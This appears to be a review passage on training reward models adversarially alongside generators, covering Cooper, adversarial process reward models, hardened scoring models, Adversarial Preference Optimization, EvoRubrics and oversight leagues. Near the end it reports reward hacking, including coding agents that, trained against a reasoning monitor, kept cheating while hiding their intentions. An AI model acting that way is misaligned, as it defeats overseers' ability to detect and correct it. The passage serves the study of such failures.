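### Cooper: a rule picks the winner

Mathematics problems allow a more reliable label. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on such problems while updating its reward model at every step. The reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and estimates whether the generator's answer is correct.

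A simple rule-based checker could have supplied the reward by itself. In a test, 96 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers, because it often failed to read unusual formats. Cooper therefore relies on the checker mainly to pick winners:

1. The generator writes 16 answers to a question, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system randomly picks one of the answers that the checker accepts as the winner.
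3. A language model rewrites the winner so that it reaches a wrong result. If the checker accepts the new version, the model tries again.
4. GRPO updates the generator using the scores, and the reward model takes a Bradley-Terry step on the pair.

If the system can't construct a valid pair, the reward model skips that question.

The loser's label is less certain than the winner's. In the same test, 28 per cent of the answers that the checker rejected were correct, so the label depends largely on the rewriting model having introduced an error as instructed. Cooper also doesn't select losers that fool the reward model. If the generator learns to disguise wrong answers, the reward model will be trained on similar answers only if the rewriting model happens to produce them.

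The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For the frozen reward model with Qwen, the paper gives an average of 38.9, but its five individual scores average 29.2.)

With the frozen reward model, rewards rose to nearly 1 during training while accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, rewards stayed around 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark hardly changed. Continually updating the reward model therefore prevented severe over-optimisation, even without searching for its weaknesses. But Cooper beat the free checker by only about half a point. Cooper may be more useful for tasks where a checker can confirm some good answers but misses most of them.

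### Corrupting one step of a solution

A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained one against an attacker that takes a correct step and tries to turn it into a convincing mistake. A program then decides whether the new step is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. It looks at the similarity of the text, the nouns and numbers, and the order of operations. Both models receive rewards:

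| Attacker's step | Discriminator's verdict | Attacker's reward | Discriminator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The attacker loses a point whenever it fails to introduce an error, so it gains nothing by confusing the discriminator with correct steps. This penalty also makes the game non-zero-sum.

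The two models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, took turns training for five updates each. Half of the discriminator's examples were correct steps, and the rest came from current and earlier versions of the attacker so that the discriminator would not forget old mistakes. Juneja and colleagues stabilised training with a KL penalty, a bonus for varied behaviour and an optimistic learning rule like those used for preference games. Removing either the bonus or the optimistic rule lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

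The attacker's mistakes became subtler over time. On a problem about rolling dice, it miscounted the odd faces early on, and later took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues used the discriminator to guide other language models as they solved problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival process reward model, although the scores in their main table imply about 2.3. The discriminator was more useful for training a generator. When they trained Gemma-3-12B with different rewards, its average accuracy on five mathematics tests changed as follows:

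| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.4% |
| Correct final answer | 49.8% |
| Strongest rival process reward model | 52.5% |
| Adversarially trained process reward model | 56.9% |

The discriminator still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the attacker had trouble producing such mistakes. If so, the automatically labeled training data would have contained few examples of them. Making the attacker larger helped more than making the discriminator larger, which fits that explanation.

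### Whether hardening improves a chatbot

Answers to ordinary chat prompts have no such check. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, instead assumed that damaging a text should never raise its score. They altered answers by swapping or deleting letters and words, replacing tokens with ones chosen using the model's gradients, or inserting unrelated sentences. They then added a penalty to the reward model's loss:

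w × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the altered answer scores no higher than the original. The reward model therefore doesn't have to learn how much worse the alteration made the answer. The full method also trained the model to withstand small changes to its internal representation of each token.

Hardening made attacks more difficult but did not stop them. Tamber and colleagues gave attackers up to 512 rounds of edits to make a rejected answer outscore the chosen one. Gradient-guided attacks succeeded 95 per cent of the time against the original reward model and 65 per cent against one hardened at medium strength. When another language model suggested the replacement words, hardening lowered the success rate only from 99 to 97 per cent, though attacks needed more edits. Training against one kind of attack often gave little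 protection against another.

To see whether hardening produces a better generator, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the original and hardened reward models. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the resulting generators' answers to 1,774 prompts. The table gives the results for the generators trained with hardened reward models against those trained with the original:

| Strength of hardening | KL penalty weight | Won | Tied | Lost |
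|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four advantages were statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the generators trained with hardened models won 52 to 54 per cent of comparisons. They also drifted less from the starting model, and least with high-strength hardening. Tamber and colleagues take better answers with less drift as a sign of less over-optimisation. No people judged the answers, so the improvement could partly reflect preferences that Gemini doesn't share with human raters.

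Medium-strength and high-strength hardening did not differ significantly in direct comparisons. The reward model hardened at high strength was slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary held-out preferences, but it trained a better generator. A developer who chose reward models only by their accuracy on such preferences would have rejected it.

### A game without fresh human ratings

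*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) treats the generator itself as the attacker. The generator tries to raise its score, while the discriminator tries to keep reference answers ahead:

min over r, max over π: E[r(generated)] − E[r(reference)]

Here r is the discriminator's score and π is the generator. In this game, the generator must stay close to its starting model, and the discriminator must keep predicting an existing set of human comparisons. The second constraint distinguishes the method from adversarial distillation, in which the discriminator learns only from reference answers.

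In practice, the discriminator's loss is

−log sigmoid(r(reference) − r(generated)) − γ × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where γ is the weight of the human comparisons. The two networks take turns training. As in adversarial distillation, each new answer automatically counts as the loser, so nobody has to rate it. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the references.

The discriminator started at 63.0 per cent accuracy on held-out human comparisons. One round of the game raised this to 66.7 per cent, and three rounds to 67.6. Further training on the old comparisons alone raised it only to 63.5, so most of the gain came from the new pairs. Without the human comparisons, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent, and the discriminator was too poor to train a generator.

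A generator trained using DPO and the improved discriminator won 74.2 per cent of comparisons with its starting model, while one trained using DPO and the original discriminator won 68.9 per cent. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged these comparisons, which may have biased the results towards the new method. Human raters also preferred the new method when they compared answers to 100 prompts.

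### Criteria that change with the generator

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to written criteria, or rubrics. Fixed criteria become less useful as the generator improves, because more of its answers meet them all. In *EvoRubrics*, the generator writes several answers to a question, and a second model writes several rubrics. A judge model checks every answer against every rubric. Each answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

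The rubric writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- **Diversity:** how much the criteria differ from each other.
- **Alignment:** how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric prepared in advance.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the generator revises them using the new one.

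The discrimination reward directly counters saturation. It is 0 for a rubric that scores all four answers 0.9, and 0.3 for one that scores two answers 0.2 and two 0.8. But a rubric could also separate answers by an irrelevant criterion, such as whether they have an odd number of paragraphs. The parts of the reward that use the reference rubric discourage this.

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. They also tried a version without reference rubrics, which measured improvement with the new rubric itself. The first two columns of the table cover medical questions, and the last two cover general conversation and instruction-following:

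| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Evolving rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| Evolving rubrics, no references | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without references, the generator improved on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to its training data, but scored below the starting model on the other three. The lack of references may not be the only reason, since training on fixed reference rubrics caused similar declines. Each result comes from a single run. Ding and colleagues describe the version without references as fully self-supervised, but it needed a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether answers met the criteria.

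### Keeping the evaluator ahead

None of these systems guarantees that the discriminator improves as fast as the generator. An oversight league, proposed in 2022, is meant to keep the discriminator ahead of the generator by training the two against each other, much as in a GAN. The proposal assumes that a sufficiently capable generator can fool any fixed discriminator, and that human raters can't improve quickly enough to keep up.

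Only the evaluator would get extra help. For example, the system could simulate several future rounds of the contest in isolation and train the present evaluator to withstand the tricks the agent develops in them. The evaluator's lead would have to stay small, because an agent that always fails has little to learn from. But the lead could never disappear, because an agent that got ahead even briefly might escape correction permanently.

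People would supply an initial set of good examples, and the agent's increasingly subtle attempts would serve as bad ones. But many evaluators fit the same initial examples, and training against the agent's attempts might not select the one people want.

Suppose all the initial examples are polite and correct. An evaluator could fit them by rewarding politeness, correctness or both. Rude and wrong answers from the agent don't help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent then gives a correct but blunt answer, the scheme labels it bad because the agent wrote it. This pushes the evaluator towards rewarding politeness, even though a human rater might have preferred the blunt answer.

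GANs offer some support for the idea, because they learn to imitate photographs even though nobody can write a formula for a realistic one. However, a GAN usually trains on a large collection of real photographs, and its images can still contain visible flaws. A modest set of examples of good behaviour would make it much easier to learn the wrong evaluator.

It is also unclear what it means for an evaluator to be ahead of an agent. An agent can never fool a crude evaluator that rejects all of its outputs, even if it can fool a far more sophisticated one. Tamber and colleagues' results show the same difficulty in practice, since a reward model that withstands one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another.

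### Errors that both models share

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that training the generator and discriminator together can stabilise their shared errors instead of removing them. Suppose the discriminator overrates confident falsehoods and the generator learns to write them. If both answers in each new pair contain the same falsehood, choosing between them won't expose it. Ding and colleagues see a similar risk in their own system, particularly because the generator and the rubric writer share a base model.

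Improving the discriminator can also teach the generator to hide an exploit. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning to detect cheating. When training also rewarded the agents for satisfying the monitor, they learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

According to the survey, human preference data from outside the loop must anchor the discriminator. It cites a system called URPO, in which rewards that a model generated for itself often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. The survey also suggests adversarial competition as a possible alternative safeguard, but competition corrects only the errors that an attacker can find and the source of the labels can recognise. The 10-point drop in accuracy when *Adversarial Preference Optimization* left out human comparisons is more direct evidence that the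 discriminator needs human data.

Old human comparisons are only a partial anchor, however, because they say little about new kinds of output. Those still need fresh ratings.

These ratings need not cover every pair. If a hardening round adds 1,000 pairs with assumed labels, a developer could ask people to judge a random 100. If they disagree with 10 of the labels, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. This check would still miss any mistake the raters share with the discriminator.
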